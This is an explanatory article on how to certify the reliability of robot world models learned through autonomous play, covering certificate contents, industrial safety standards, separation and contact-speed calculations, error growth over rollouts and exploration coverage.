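# Certifying the reliability of robot world models learned through autonomous exploration

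## What a self-learned world model is and what a certificate for it would say

A robot's world model is a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe next, given its past observations and the actions it takes. A robot arm can use one to estimate where a cup will end up before pushing it. Some robots now gather the training data themselves, handling objects for hours with no demonstrations and no fixed task. Roboticists call this autonomous exploration, and its loosely structured form "play". Certifying the resulting model means establishing how far its predictions differ from real outcomes and how often, using evidence that an outsider can check. This matters most when people are within reach of the robot, because a robot that acts on a wrong prediction can push a hot pan into someone's hand.

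In 1943 the British psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the brain keeps a small-scale model of reality and rehearses events in it, according to *世界模型* (2026), an overview in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea into deep learning in 2018 with a program that learned a model of a video game and could practise in that model instead of the game. Investment has followed, with disclosed funding for "physical AI" reaching $7.38 billion in the first seven months of 2026, compared with $3.77 billion in all of 2025, according to CB Insights figures cited by 科技日报.

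The term "world model" has become muddled. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today" (ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). *A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers disagree about whether a world model must generate video and whether it must take actions as input. It concluded that the common ground is an internal representation of how the environment changes and how actions affect it.

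### Inputs, outputs and the two main forms

For certification the action-based meaning is the useful one, and it fits on a line:

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, use this form for a robot that learns from its own play. Here xₜ is what the robot senses at step t, which in *PlayWorld* means several camera images plus the arm's readings of its own position, and aₜ is the robot's action at that step. The output is a probability distribution, since the same push can leave a cup in slightly different places. To predict further ahead, the program feeds each predicted step back in, as if the robot had observed it, and predicts the next one. This chain of predictions is called a rollout, and its length, in steps or seconds, is the horizon. Long rollouts tend to drift because an error at step 3 becomes part of the input at step 4.

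Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, do not count a model that produces believable video as a world model unless its predictions change with the robot's actions in a way that helps the robot decide what to do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, also exclude the policy, the program that maps observations to actions, unless it explicitly predicts the future. A certificate for a world model therefore covers the model's predictions, but not whether the policy uses them sensibly.

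World models come in two main forms. A video world model predicts future camera images. Most current ones use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages to produce an image, guided by the robot's actions. A latent world model predicts a compact list of numbers called the latent state. As *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes, an encoder compresses what the robot observes into a state sₜ, and a dynamics predictor, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), computes the next state from that state and the action alone. The state sₜ must therefore contain everything relevant to predicting the future. If an earlier lift revealed that a jug was full and the encoder dropped that fact, the prediction for the next push may be badly off.

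The choice of form affects what an assessor can check. A person watching a predicted video can spot errors such as a cup passing through a kettle. But image-based training, as Wang and colleagues point out, uses model capacity on texture and lighting, while success at manipulation often depends on contacts and small changes of geometry. Latent rollouts take less computation, which suits planning, but the latent state may lack the quantities an assessor wants to see. In both cases, a claim in millimetres requires extracting the object's position, with a tracker for predicted images or a trained readout for latent states, and any errors in that step also count against the claim.

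### Learning from play, and what the model is for

Yin and colleagues automated play with two learned components. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, looks at the current camera view and proposes a task in words, such as pushing an object forward, deliberately varying the wording. A policy that follows such instructions then attempts the task, well or badly. Joint limits prevent drastic motions, and when an object drifts toward the edge of the arm's reach, the system instructs the arm to bring it back. The setup ran unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time, including overnight, and produced 30 hours of data on three small sets of objects. Much of the data's value comes from the failed attempts, because people who demonstrate a task mostly succeed, and models trained on their demonstrations tend to predict success even when the real gripper misses. This "hallucinated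 success" was the most common failure of the comparison models. A hallucination here is a predicted event that looks plausible but would not happen.

Engineers use the finished model in three ways, each with different accuracy requirements. One is choosing actions. A planner proposes several candidates, the model predicts the outcome of each, and the robot carries out the one with the best prediction. Wang and colleagues warn that repeated search can amplify a model's bias, because it keeps optimising against the same imperfect predictor. Some actions will be chosen only because the model's predictions for them are wrong. Errors in use can therefore be larger than errors on randomly chosen pushes, so a test on random pushes may overstate the model's accuracy.

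Engineers also test or train policies inside the model, which saves time and reduces risk to the real robot. Yin and colleagues compared 18 policies, each with 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones, and the predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.88. Training inside the model improved real-world success rates by up to 65%. These are good results for ranking and improving policies, where errors on single trials can average out, but they give little information about whether any one prediction is accurate to within a hand's width.

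The remaining use is to warn of danger by predicting a slip, a jam or a collision early enough for the robot to stop. *MAIA* (2026) uses world models with several kinds of input to anticipate anomalies in contact-rich manipulation. Good average performance gives little assurance here, since one missed warning may hurt someone.

### Where the models stand in 2026

World models remain weak at predicting contact. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, gave seven representative models the opening images and recorded actions of real episodes, then compared the predicted video with the real recording. Some rollouts reproduced the arm's motion accurately but got the object wrong. In one episode the gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the predicted video shows a successful grasp. O'Shei (2026), in *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps*, reports that NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored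 89.4 on the spatial alignment of the arm and 45.4 on that of the handled object. The arm is easier to predict because the commands largely determine where it goes. A score averaged over the whole picture can therefore hide important errors in predicting the object.

Existing benchmarks were built for purposes other than certification. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, catalogued 160 of them: 113 score task success, 43 score predictions or generated video without acting on them, and only four turn predictions into executed actions. According to *GigaWorld-1*, a study with more than 324,000 simulated rollouts paired with real executions, the properties that make a world model reliable for assessing policies are still poorly understood. Among the metrics that Wang and colleagues tabulate, the closest to a safety claim is probably rollout divergence,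 the average squared distance between predicted and real states, but this average can stay small even when one prediction in a hundred is badly wrong.

### The parts of a reliability claim

To see what a certificate would need instead, suppose an arm on a kitchen counter has learned a world model from 30 hours of unattended play. Its developer claims that the model can predict the position of a pushed or carried object over 2 seconds (20 steps) to within 50 mm in all but 1 of 1,000 predictions. These figures are illustrative. Each prediction is a complete 2-second rollout, and it fails if the predicted position is more than 50 mm off at any step.

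The developer's sentence contains a horizon, an error limit and a failure rate. A certificate needs five more entries before anyone could check it.

| Part of the claim | Illustrative entry for the kitchen-counter arm |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model in use after the 30 hours of play, with no later training |
| Robot | This arm, with its gripper, cameras and motion controller |
| Objects | A list of objects from play, or a defined population of kitchen objects |
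| Conditions | Dry, level counter; normal room lighting; pushes and carries below a set speed, as chosen by a named planner; no hands in the workspace |
| Horizon | 2 seconds (20 steps) |
| Error limit | 50 mm |
| Failure rate | At most 1 prediction in 1,000 |
| Confidence | 95% |

The version matters because a robot that explores on its own can keep learning, and every round of training produces a different model. More data usually helps, though not evenly. When Yin and colleagues increased the training data from 6 to 30 hours of robot play, the predicted images came closer to the real ones for successful grasps, missed grasps, slides, slips and deformations, but got slightly worse for collisions. The decline was small, but collisions are what a safety assessor would care about, and an overall average would have hidden it.

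The robot entry has to cover the controller as well as the hardware, since Yin and colleagues list a mismatch between the control modes used in data collection and later evaluation as a source of error. The conditions should include the source of the actions. Duan and colleagues tested human-operated and policy-generated motions separately because a policy's motions include hesitation, jitter and corrections. A claim is nearly meaningless without a time horizon. O'Shei reports that the visual fidelity score of Cosmos 3 fell from 53.99 over the first thirty seconds of an episode to 26.60 over the full sequence.

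The certificate must state what the failure rate is counted over, such as individual predictions. If the arm makes back-to-back 2-second predictions, an hour of continuous handling contains 1,800 of them. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 predictions then allows nearly two misses an hour. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm a miss could cause.

The failure rate in a certificate describes how often the model misses under the stated conditions, and the confidence describes how strong the evidence for that rate is. Suppose the certificate permits a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. A model that misses 2 times in 1,000 still has about a 14% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 1,000 independent trials without a miss. To support the permitted rate with 95% confidence, the assessor needs about 3,000 independent trials with no misses.

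Testing, validation and third-party certification can each support such a document, and people often confuse them. Testing means running trials and recording the errors. Validation is a judgement that the evidence shows the model is fit for a stated use. (In machine learning, the word also means tuning a model on held-out data.) The correlation of 0.88 could help validate a model for comparing policies, but would do very little to validate the same model for work beside a person. In third-party certification, an independent body examines the evidence against stated requirements and attests that the claim holds. Independence helps because an outside assessor can choose test objects that the developer has never seen. Whether the law requires such a body depends on the product and the jurisdiction.

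### Familiar objects, novel objects and unseen situations

The entry for objects has the most influence on what kind of evidence is sufficient. A familiar object is a physical object that the robot handled during exploration, such as one particular blue mug. Assessors can push that mug from new starting positions as often as they like and use the error count to support a claim about it. With enough trials on each item, they can make the same kind of claim about every object on the list. These claims don't cover a mug that looks identical but has a heavier base.

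A novel object is one that the robot never handled during exploration and that comes from a stated population, such as all the rigid items under one kilogram in a particular shop's kitchen range. Because the object varies from case to case, the number of different objects matters more than the number of pushes. A thousand pushes of one new mug provide evidence about only that mug. The results support a statistical claim about other objects from the same range if assessors draw the objects at random, but not if the developer picked them or nobody defined the range.

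An unseen situation, such as a person's hand entering the workspace, differs in kind from those in the exploration and the tests. Assessors have no sample of such situations, so they have no basis for assigning them a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. They can turn some into tested conditions, for example by placing a dummy hand on the counter in various poses. For the rest, they need to claim instead that the robot will detect that it has left its tested range, or that a protective measure such as a certified stop works whether or not the prediction is right. Because the arm played unattended for those 30 hours, its data contain no hands, and the model has had no chance to learn what happens when someone reaches for the cup the arm is pushing.

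## Setting how accurate the model must be near people

Nothing so far justifies the 50 mm or the 1 in 1,000 in the kitchen-counter arm's claim. Whether they are strict enough depends on what happens when a prediction is wrong. If a laser scanner stops the arm whenever someone comes close, the result may be a broken cup, but the same error can scald someone if the prediction is all that keeps the arm from pushing a kettle into their hand. The developer therefore has to decide the model's role before choosing any number.

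### Independent protection or safety function

In one role, the model helps the arm do its work while separate equipment protects people. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes such an arrangement. A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at normal speed while both fields are clear, slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when the person enters the protective field. This protection is independent because the scanner and the stop work equally well whether or not the world model is right.

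In the other role, the model performs a safety function, meaning a function whose failure could increase the risk of injury. Suppose the arm keeps pushing a pan while someone chops vegetables beside it, because the model predicts the pan will stop 10 cm short of their hand. If no other equipment would intervene, the model serves the same purpose as a light curtain, and an assessor should expect comparable evidence for it.

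Safety functions also need a specification. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide by Germany's statutory accident insurers to the main standard for machine safety controls, lists what designers must define, including the event that triggers the function, the reaction it must produce, the permitted response time and the required reliability. For a light curtain, the trigger is an interrupted beam. For a world model it would be a predicted collision, so the safety function may never activate if the prediction is wrong.

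One robot can combine both roles. For example, a scanner may protect people from the moving arm while only the model guards against splashes. For each hazard, the developer should record what limits the harm if the prediction fails.

### What performance level d requires

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e, the highest. The grade depends partly on the average number of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that could leave the function unable to protect anyone. For level d, the rate is at least 10⁻⁷ but less than 10⁻⁶ per hour, which means less than one dangerous failure in 114 years of continuous running on average. Level a allows almost 10⁻⁴ per hour, according to the component maker IDEC, and level e requires less than 10⁻⁷, according to Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*.

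The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, generally required level d. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026), Part 1 of the 2025 edition still requires level d, or the comparable SIL 2 from a related family of standards, for Class II robots, but only level b or SIL 1 for Class I. A Class I robot has a manipulator of at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 N and moves no faster than 250 mm/s. An arm that moves at 1 m/s is therefore in Class II.

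Part 2, which covers complete installations, sets a default level for each safety function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports level c for an emergency stop and level d for a protective stop, the kind a scanner triggers. Designers can depart from a default if they do a more comprehensive risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the annex with these defaults as informative, but the contents page published by ISO (2025) lists it as normative, which makes it binding. Level d is therefore a sensible benchmark for a function that keeps a robot from hurting someone nearby, although the standard does not require it for every function.

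The standard may not apply to the arm. ISO excludes household consumer products from Part 2, so for a home kitchen, level d is a benchmark borrowed from industry. Part 2 also excludes hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access. It could apply to a canteen kitchen with trained staff, but it does not cover hazards related to hygiene or food processing. Personal care robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482:2014, which Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, list among the current robot safety standards. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

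### The gap between 1 in 1,000 and level d

The arm's claim allows 1.8 overshoots of the 50 mm limit an hour. Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the claim's rate is more than 1.8 million times higher. Commercial robot arms already do better than the level requires. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* lists a dangerous failure rate below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each safety function, more than ten million times lower than the overshoot rate the claim allows.

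Few of those overshoots would injure anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a hand is near the object in 1 prediction out of 20, that the error points toward the hand in 1 of 4 such cases, and that the resulting contact causes an injury 1 time in 100. At 1.8 overshoots an hour, there would be about one injury in 4,400 hours, or one every year and a half at eight hours a day. That is still more than 200 times the rate at which a level d function is allowed to fail, and most failures of such a function would not injure anyone either.

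Designers also risk counting the same mitigating factor twice. Under ISO 13849-1, they normally choose the required level by considering how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. If rare exposure has already helped to justify level d instead of e, the designer cannot use it again to discount the failures. Errors on the safe side, such as the pan stopping farther from the hand than predicted, are not failures of the safety function.

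Even a much lower error rate would not be enough to show that a world model is reliable near people. The failure frequencies in ISO 13849-1 are based largely on how long components such as relays and sensors last before they fail dangerously. For software, the standard relies on controlled development and verification, and DGUV notes that it contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI. A world model's errors are also likely to cluster. If it misjudges one heavy mug, it will probably misjudge it each time, so an average error rate across all objects is a poor measure of the model's reliability in the household that owns the mug.

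One uncertified component can limit the safety claim for a whole protective system. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports this problem in a walking robot, whose stopping time depends partly on its balance software. Because that software was not certified, the paper could give only a worst-case separation distance based on measured stops, rather than a certified distance. A world model in the stopping chain would raise the same problem.

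Robot learning in general is some way from meeting industrial requirements. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 large, broadly trained robot models against 149 criteria, and the highest-rated model met only a fraction of them. Supporting level d by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. The practical choice today is to protect people from the arm with certified equipment and use the model only for the hazards that this equipment leaves.

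### Hazards that a protective stop leaves

Most protective systems track the distance between a person's body and the robot. They work well when the robot itself is the hazard, because a stopped arm cannot swing into anyone, but stopping the arm does not necessarily stop an object it was moving.

A pushed object can keep sliding after the arm stops. On a counter with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a mug moving at 0.5 m/s slides another 42 mm, and at 1 m/s it slides 170 mm. Stopping the arm doesn't stop a dropped object either. An object dropped from 40 cm above the counter lands in under 0.3 seconds, before an arm that needs 0.4 seconds to react and brake has stopped.

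Sometimes the stop itself causes the harm. Braking steadily from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds tilts the surface of the liquid in a carried pan by about 19 degrees. In a pan 20 cm wide, the liquid rises about 34 mm at the front edge, and it may slosh higher. If the arm was moving toward the person whose approach triggered the stop, any soup that spills will go toward that person.

Toppling is harder to predict because a small difference can determine whether an object slides or falls. For example, a bottle with a base 70 mm wide might stand on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.4. A slow horizontal push makes it slide if applied less than about 88 mm above the surface, and tips it over if applied higher. Near that height, if the gripper touches the bottle 5 mm higher than predicted, the neck may land a full bottle's length from its predicted position.

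Separation rules cover some of the objects a robot moves. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* explains that designers generally compute the separation distance separately for the robot's links, its tool and its load. The protected volume in *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* also includes parts attached to the tool. These rules cover a firmly gripped tray, but not a pushed mug or the coffee in it, because neither is attached to the robot.

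The seriousness of the remaining hazards depends on the objects the robot handles. ISO contrasts a small harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of tissues. Two overshoots an hour might be a nuisance with plastic cups of cold water, but they would be indefensible with boiling water. The developer can fit lids, put a raised lip on the counter, lower the speed or remove hot liquids from the certificate's list of objects. The acceptable failure rate should depend only on the harm that remains after such measures. If that harm is still serious, the model is performing a safety function.

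### How prediction error affects separation distance

The error limit in millimetres comes from geometry. The natural starting point is speed and separation monitoring, a method that keeps the robot far enough from a person to stop before they touch. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 defines the protective separation distance as:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

The table gives an example at constant speeds. The person walks toward the robot at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves toward the person at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

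| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| Sr | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| Ss | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.15 m for C, Zd and Zr together |
| Zd | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | Included above |
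| Zr | Uncertainty in the robot's position | Included above |
| Sp | Protective separation distance | 1.04 m |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 includes this method. Hartmann and colleagues report that the formulas are now in Annex L, which is normative, so following them no longer requires a separate specification. The calculation must cover the robot's motion until it has stopped. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that checking only the present distance is not conservative, because the gap can shrink further while the robot brakes.

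The formula has no term for the predicted position of an object. For a carried object, the closest term is Zr, the robot's position uncertainty. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* gives a typical Zr of 0.1 mm and treats it as negligible. Adding an object-position error of 50 mm, which is 500 times as large, raises the separation distance from 1.04 m to 1.09 m. An error of 200 mm raises it to 1.24 m.

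The developer can allow for the error by slowing the robot instead of keeping it farther from people. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) rearranges the separation rule to give the highest permitted robot speed at a given distance. With the same braking rate and the distance fixed at 1.04 m, an error of 0.05 m cuts the permitted speed from 1.0 to 0.94 m/s, and an error of 0.20 m cuts it to 0.76 m/s.

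But 1.04 m is too far apart for a robot and a person sharing a counter. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives an example closer to kitchen work. With a robot moving at 0.3 m/s, a person at 0.8 m/s and a total reaction and stopping time of 0.23 seconds, the required separation is about 0.35 m. A 50 mm error adds 14% to that distance, and a 200 mm error adds 57%. The same error is a larger share of a shorter separation, so slow, close work needs a more accurate model.

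The assumed speed of the person matters at least as much. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* takes its approach speeds from ISO 13855, which gives 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. Using 2.0 m/s raises the 0.35 m in the example to 0.63 m, a far bigger change than the 50 mm error caused. A developer who uses 0.8 m/s needs a good reason to assume that nobody will reach across faster than that.

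If a learned model supplies any of these terms, its computing time also counts. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that the reaction times and position uncertainties must include worst-case execution time and allow for hardware faults. If a model usually answers in 80 milliseconds but occasionally takes 400, the reaction time must include at least 400 milliseconds for the model.

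### How prediction error affects contact speed

When people and robots work too closely for separation, designers can allow contact and limit its force. The permitted speed follows from an energy balance. On impact, the kinetic energy of the closing motion, ½μv², goes into compressing the body part, which acts like a spring with stiffness k. A spring compressed to force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives:

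v = F/√(μk)

Here μ is the reduced mass, given by 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h, where m_r is the robot's effective mass and m_h is the body part's.

For the hands and fingers, ISO/TS 15066 gives force limits of 140 N for clamping and 280 N for a brief impact, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. Hartmann and colleagues report that Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 retains the limits, which cover 29 body regions. The annex is informative, meaning not binding, but the main text refers to it, which makes it hard to ignore. If the arm and its load have an effective mass of 5 kg, the reduced mass μ is 0.54 kg and the permitted speed for a brief impact is 280/√(0.54 × 75,000), or about 1.4 m/s.

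This result assumes that the hand can recoil. If the object pins the hand against a wall, the full 5 kg must come to rest against the hand, and the force limit drops to 140 N. The same energy balance then gives 0.23 m/s, one sixth of the earlier speed, without counting any continued push from the motors. So a model that wrongly predicts room for the hand to move can make a forbidden speed look acceptable. Sharp edges can lower the limit further because, according to IBF Solutions, pressure limits matter most there.

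A position error can have the same effect. Suppose the arm brakes from 1 m/s so that the object it carries will have slowed to 0.23 m/s by the time it could reach a hand. If the object is 50 mm farther forward than predicted, it reaches the hand while still moving at 0.62 m/s. The clamping force would be about 380 N, nearly three times the limit. The planner can prevent this by making the arm finish braking 50 mm sooner, which adds less than 0.2 seconds to the movement. Allowing for a 200 mm error would add about 0.7 seconds to every approach.

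### Deriving the 50 mm limit

The model's error limit is thus the clearance that remains after subtracting all other allowances. Suppose the kitchen-counter arm pushes objects at up to 0.5 m/s and the planner keeps their intended stopping points at least 120 mm from the strip of counter where people rest their hands. An unplanned stop can let an object slide a further 42 mm. Locating the hand may add another 20 mm of error, the value that *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumes for human sensing. That leaves 58 mm, which the developer rounds down to 50 mm.

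These figures are illustrative, but an assessor should ask for figures like them. The error limit depends on the counter, the speed and the friction coefficient. Halving the speed to 0.25 m/s, for example, shortens the slide to 11 mm and leaves room for an 89 mm error. If a model narrowly misses its target, slowing the robot may be better than training the model for another week.

The limit also applies to the point on the object nearest the person. A model that places the centre of a frying pan within 10 mm can still get its rotation wrong, and an error of 15 degrees moves the end of a 200 mm handle by about 52 mm. That error uses up the whole allowance, and a claim about centres alone doesn't cover it.

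### How small errors grow over a rollout

Engineers often know the model's error after one step better than its error after 20 steps. A simple bound connects the two. Let ε be the largest one-step error when the model starts from the true state. Let L be the most the model can amplify a difference in its input, so that two starting states 1 mm apart lead to predictions at most L mm apart.

After one step, starting from the correct position, the error is at most ε. Each later step carries forward the old error, multiplied by at most L, and adds a new error of at most ε. In general:

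e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + ε

Repeating this for H steps gives ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹). When L is not 1, the sum simplifies to:

e(H) ≤ ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is exactly 1, the errors add up to Hε. With an error of 1 mm per step over 20 steps, the bound is then 20 mm, well within the 50 mm limit. With L = 1.1 the bound is 57 mm, which exceeds the limit, and with L = 1.2 it is 187 mm. A small one-step error is therefore not enough to show that the model meets the limit without some knowledge of L.

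The developer can bring the L = 1.1 model's error bound back under 50 mm by reducing the one-step error to 0.87 mm, or by shortening the horizon to 18 steps, where the bound is 46 mm. Shortening the horizon is often easier, but it still has to be long enough to be useful. To prevent an accident by stopping, the robot has to predict at least as far ahead as the 0.4 seconds it takes to react and brake, plus the time the object takes to settle. A 2-second horizon helps it avoid starting a push that will end badly.

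The calculation assumes that the model starts with the object's exact position. An initial error e(0) adds Lᴴe(0) to the bound. If the camera misplaces a mug by 5 mm, the bound grows by 5 mm when L = 1, but by 34 mm when L = 1.1, which brings it to 91 mm. In such cases, a better camera may reduce the bound more than better training would.

The bound requires ε to be the worst one-step error in the conditions of use, so an average error of 1 mm is not enough. The state also includes speed and rotation, so L depends on how the developer weighs a degree of rotation against a millimetre of position.

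Contact is the hardest case for the bound. While an arm carries a cup through open space, a small difference in position usually stays small, and L may be close to 1. At the height where a pushed bottle switches from sliding to tipping, two nearly identical pushes have outcomes a bottle's length apart, so L must be large. Using the worst L for the whole rollout makes the bound too large to be useful, while using the L for open space leaves out the accidents. The bound is good for deciding how small the one-step error should be, but the evidence for a certificate has to come from measuring complete 20-step rollouts that include contact.

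### Counting errors that hide danger

If the pan stops 50 mm short of its predicted position, the person beside the arm has more room than expected, but if it overshoots by 50 mm, it may reach their hand. Most accuracy scores are the same for both errors because they depend only on the size of the difference.

Suppose two models have identical overall scores, each missing the 50 mm limit 10 times in 10,000 predictions, exactly the permitted 1 in 1,000. One underestimates the danger once and overestimates it nine times, and the other does the reverse. In five and a half hours of continuous handling, the better model underestimates the danger about once, and the worse one does so more than eight times.

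Underestimating risk is dangerous because the robot keeps going. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software had misclassified the situation, and its planner began to pull over when it should have stayed put. A cautious error would have kept the vehicle still.

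The assessor also needs to count rare events separately. Suppose a bottle topples in 1 push out of 2,000. A model that predicts all the other pushes correctly but never predicts a topple would still meet the 1 in 1,000 target, because it is wrong only once in 2,000 predictions. The assessor therefore needs to know how many of the actual topples the model predicted, and the same goes for spills, drops and collisions.

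Overestimates cause false alarms, which interrupt the work, and an abrupt stop can spill what the arm is carrying. People also tend to switch off or work around equipment that keeps stopping for no reason. DGUV reports that ISO 13849-1 now requires designers to minimise any motivation to defeat a safety function. The developer can make some dangerous misses harmless by treating every object as, say, 20 mm closer to the person than predicted, but this also causes more unnecessary stops. Choosing the margin sensibly requires measuring both the dangerous misses and the unnecessary stops.

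## Checking what the robot's exploration covered

The 50 mm limit applies to every push and carry within the certificate's conditions, but 30 hours of play may include thousands of gentle pushes and no fast carries of a heavy pan. Before testing the model, an assessor should check the data coverage, meaning which states, actions and contacts the data contain. Outside this coverage the model extrapolates, so an error rate measured within it may not hold. The gaps depend largely on how the robot chose its actions.

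### How robots choose what to explore

Random motion is a slow way to learn about objects because most of it touches nothing. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, steered exploration by disagreement instead. Their method, Plan2Explore, trains five small predictors alongside the world model. The five start from different random settings and receive the data in different orders, so their predictions differ most where data are scarce. Their disagreement about taking action a in state s is the variance of their predictions:

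D(s, a) = Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)² / (K − 1)

Here K is the number of predictors, μₖ is the outcome that predictor k predicts, and μ̄ is the average of all K predictions. The program searches inside the world model for actions with high expected disagreement among the predictors, tries them and retrains on the results. Disagreement is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data would reduce. In *Plan2Explore* (Rybkin, Hafner and Pathak, 2020), simulated bodies using this method jumped, ran and flipped, while random actions left them close to where they started.

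*ALAN* (Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak, 2023) tested an earlier curiosity-driven method on a real robot. The method kept gathering data about the robot's own arm, which filled much of the camera image, and never picked up a knife. ALAN masks out the arm and measures how much the rest of the image changes. It favours actions that cause a large change or whose effect on the objects is uncertain. After 100 to 150 short attempts per object in two toy kitchens, the robot could open a cabinet and a fridge, and it picked up the knife in 6 of 10 trials. People still had to step in when the knife or a pan fell. Each attempt began near an object that a detector had found, so the data clustered around those objects.

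### PlayWorld's collection pipeline

For PlayWorld, Yin and colleagues considered sending the robot wherever the world model was most uncertain, but found this hard to do reliably. The uncertainty estimates shift whenever the model is retrained, which makes them an unstable guide for a moving robot and complicates safety monitoring. They aimed for varied behaviour instead, using the following cycle:

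1. A vision-language model checks the camera image for objects outside a square of table marked with tape. If it finds one, it outputs an instruction to move that object toward the centre. This is the reset.
2. If every object is inside the square, the model proposes a short task, such as putting one object on another, and varies the verbs and nouns.
3. A general-purpose policy called π0.5-DROID attempts the task. Odd wording, such as "orange rectangle" for a block, often changes how the arm moves, and the system uses this as a source of variety.
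4. Throughout the attempt, a software filter keeps each joint within set limits.
5. The system records three camera views and the arm's position, then starts again with the objects wherever they ended up.

People monitored the robot occasionally, and some runs continued overnight with nobody present. The rules that made unattended runs possible also left gaps in the data. The joint limits exclude drastic motions, and the resets keep objects away from the table's edge, where they could fall. The vision-language model is instructed to ignore anything off the table, so an object that falls overnight probably stays out of the data until someone picks it up.

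Yin and colleagues compared the coverage of a robot's play with a bowl, a carrot and a toy polar bear to that of two datasets collected by people operating the arm remotely, one of task demonstrations and one of free play. They converted the camera images into lists of numbers with CLIP, an image encoder, and plotted these on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, which places similar images close together. A person then labelled the points by type of interaction. The robot's data spread more widely and included missed grasps, collisions and slips, while the human-collected data formed a tighter cluster, mostly of successes. The robot's data also spread more widely when the amounts of data were equal.

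This is good evidence that robot play is more varied than demonstrations, but it is too coarse for certification. Distances and areas on a t-SNE map are unreliable measures of variety, and images of the same jug when full and when empty could land on almost the same point. Variety can also be of the wrong kind. When Yin and colleagues used world models to predict how often policies would succeed, the model trained on human free play did worst. They suggest that the variety in the play data did not match the situations the policies produced.

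### What theory guarantees

Under strong assumptions, an exploring robot can be certain to learn everything within its reach eventually. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, proved this for a method called OPAX. They assume that the state x follows an unknown rule f, plus noise w, when the robot applies a control input u:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) + wₖ

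After each episode, the learned model gives a prediction μ and an epistemic uncertainty σ for every combination of state and input. OPAX plans the trajectory that could yield the most information. Where several outcomes are plausible, it plans as if the most informative one will happen, which is why the method is called optimistic.

Suppose the robot has completed N episodes of T steps each. The theorem says that, with high probability, the largest σ² that any permitted policy can expect to meet along a trajectory is at most a constant times:

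βT√(Tγ/N)

β is the factor that turns σ into a confidence interval, and γ measures how much there is to learn about f. Both depend on N, but for common smooth functions they grow slowly enough for the bound to shrink toward zero. If β and γ stayed fixed, halving the guaranteed σ would take 16 times as many episodes, or 480 hours of play instead of 30. The theorem also leaves the constant in the bound unspecified, so an assessor cannot use it to calculate how large σ is after 30 hours.

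The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- **Calibration.** With high probability, the true outcome function stays within βσ of the prediction everywhere and after every episode. This follows from the smoothness assumption for Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model, but developers of neural networks have to assume it or check it.
- **Smoothness.** The function f belongs to a known family of well-behaved functions. Contact strains this assumption, as with the bottle that switches abruptly from sliding to tipping.
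- **Noise.** The noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step and equally strong everywhere. A version of the theorem with weaker noise assumptions replaces β with βᵀ. With β = 2 and 20 steps, that factor is about a million.
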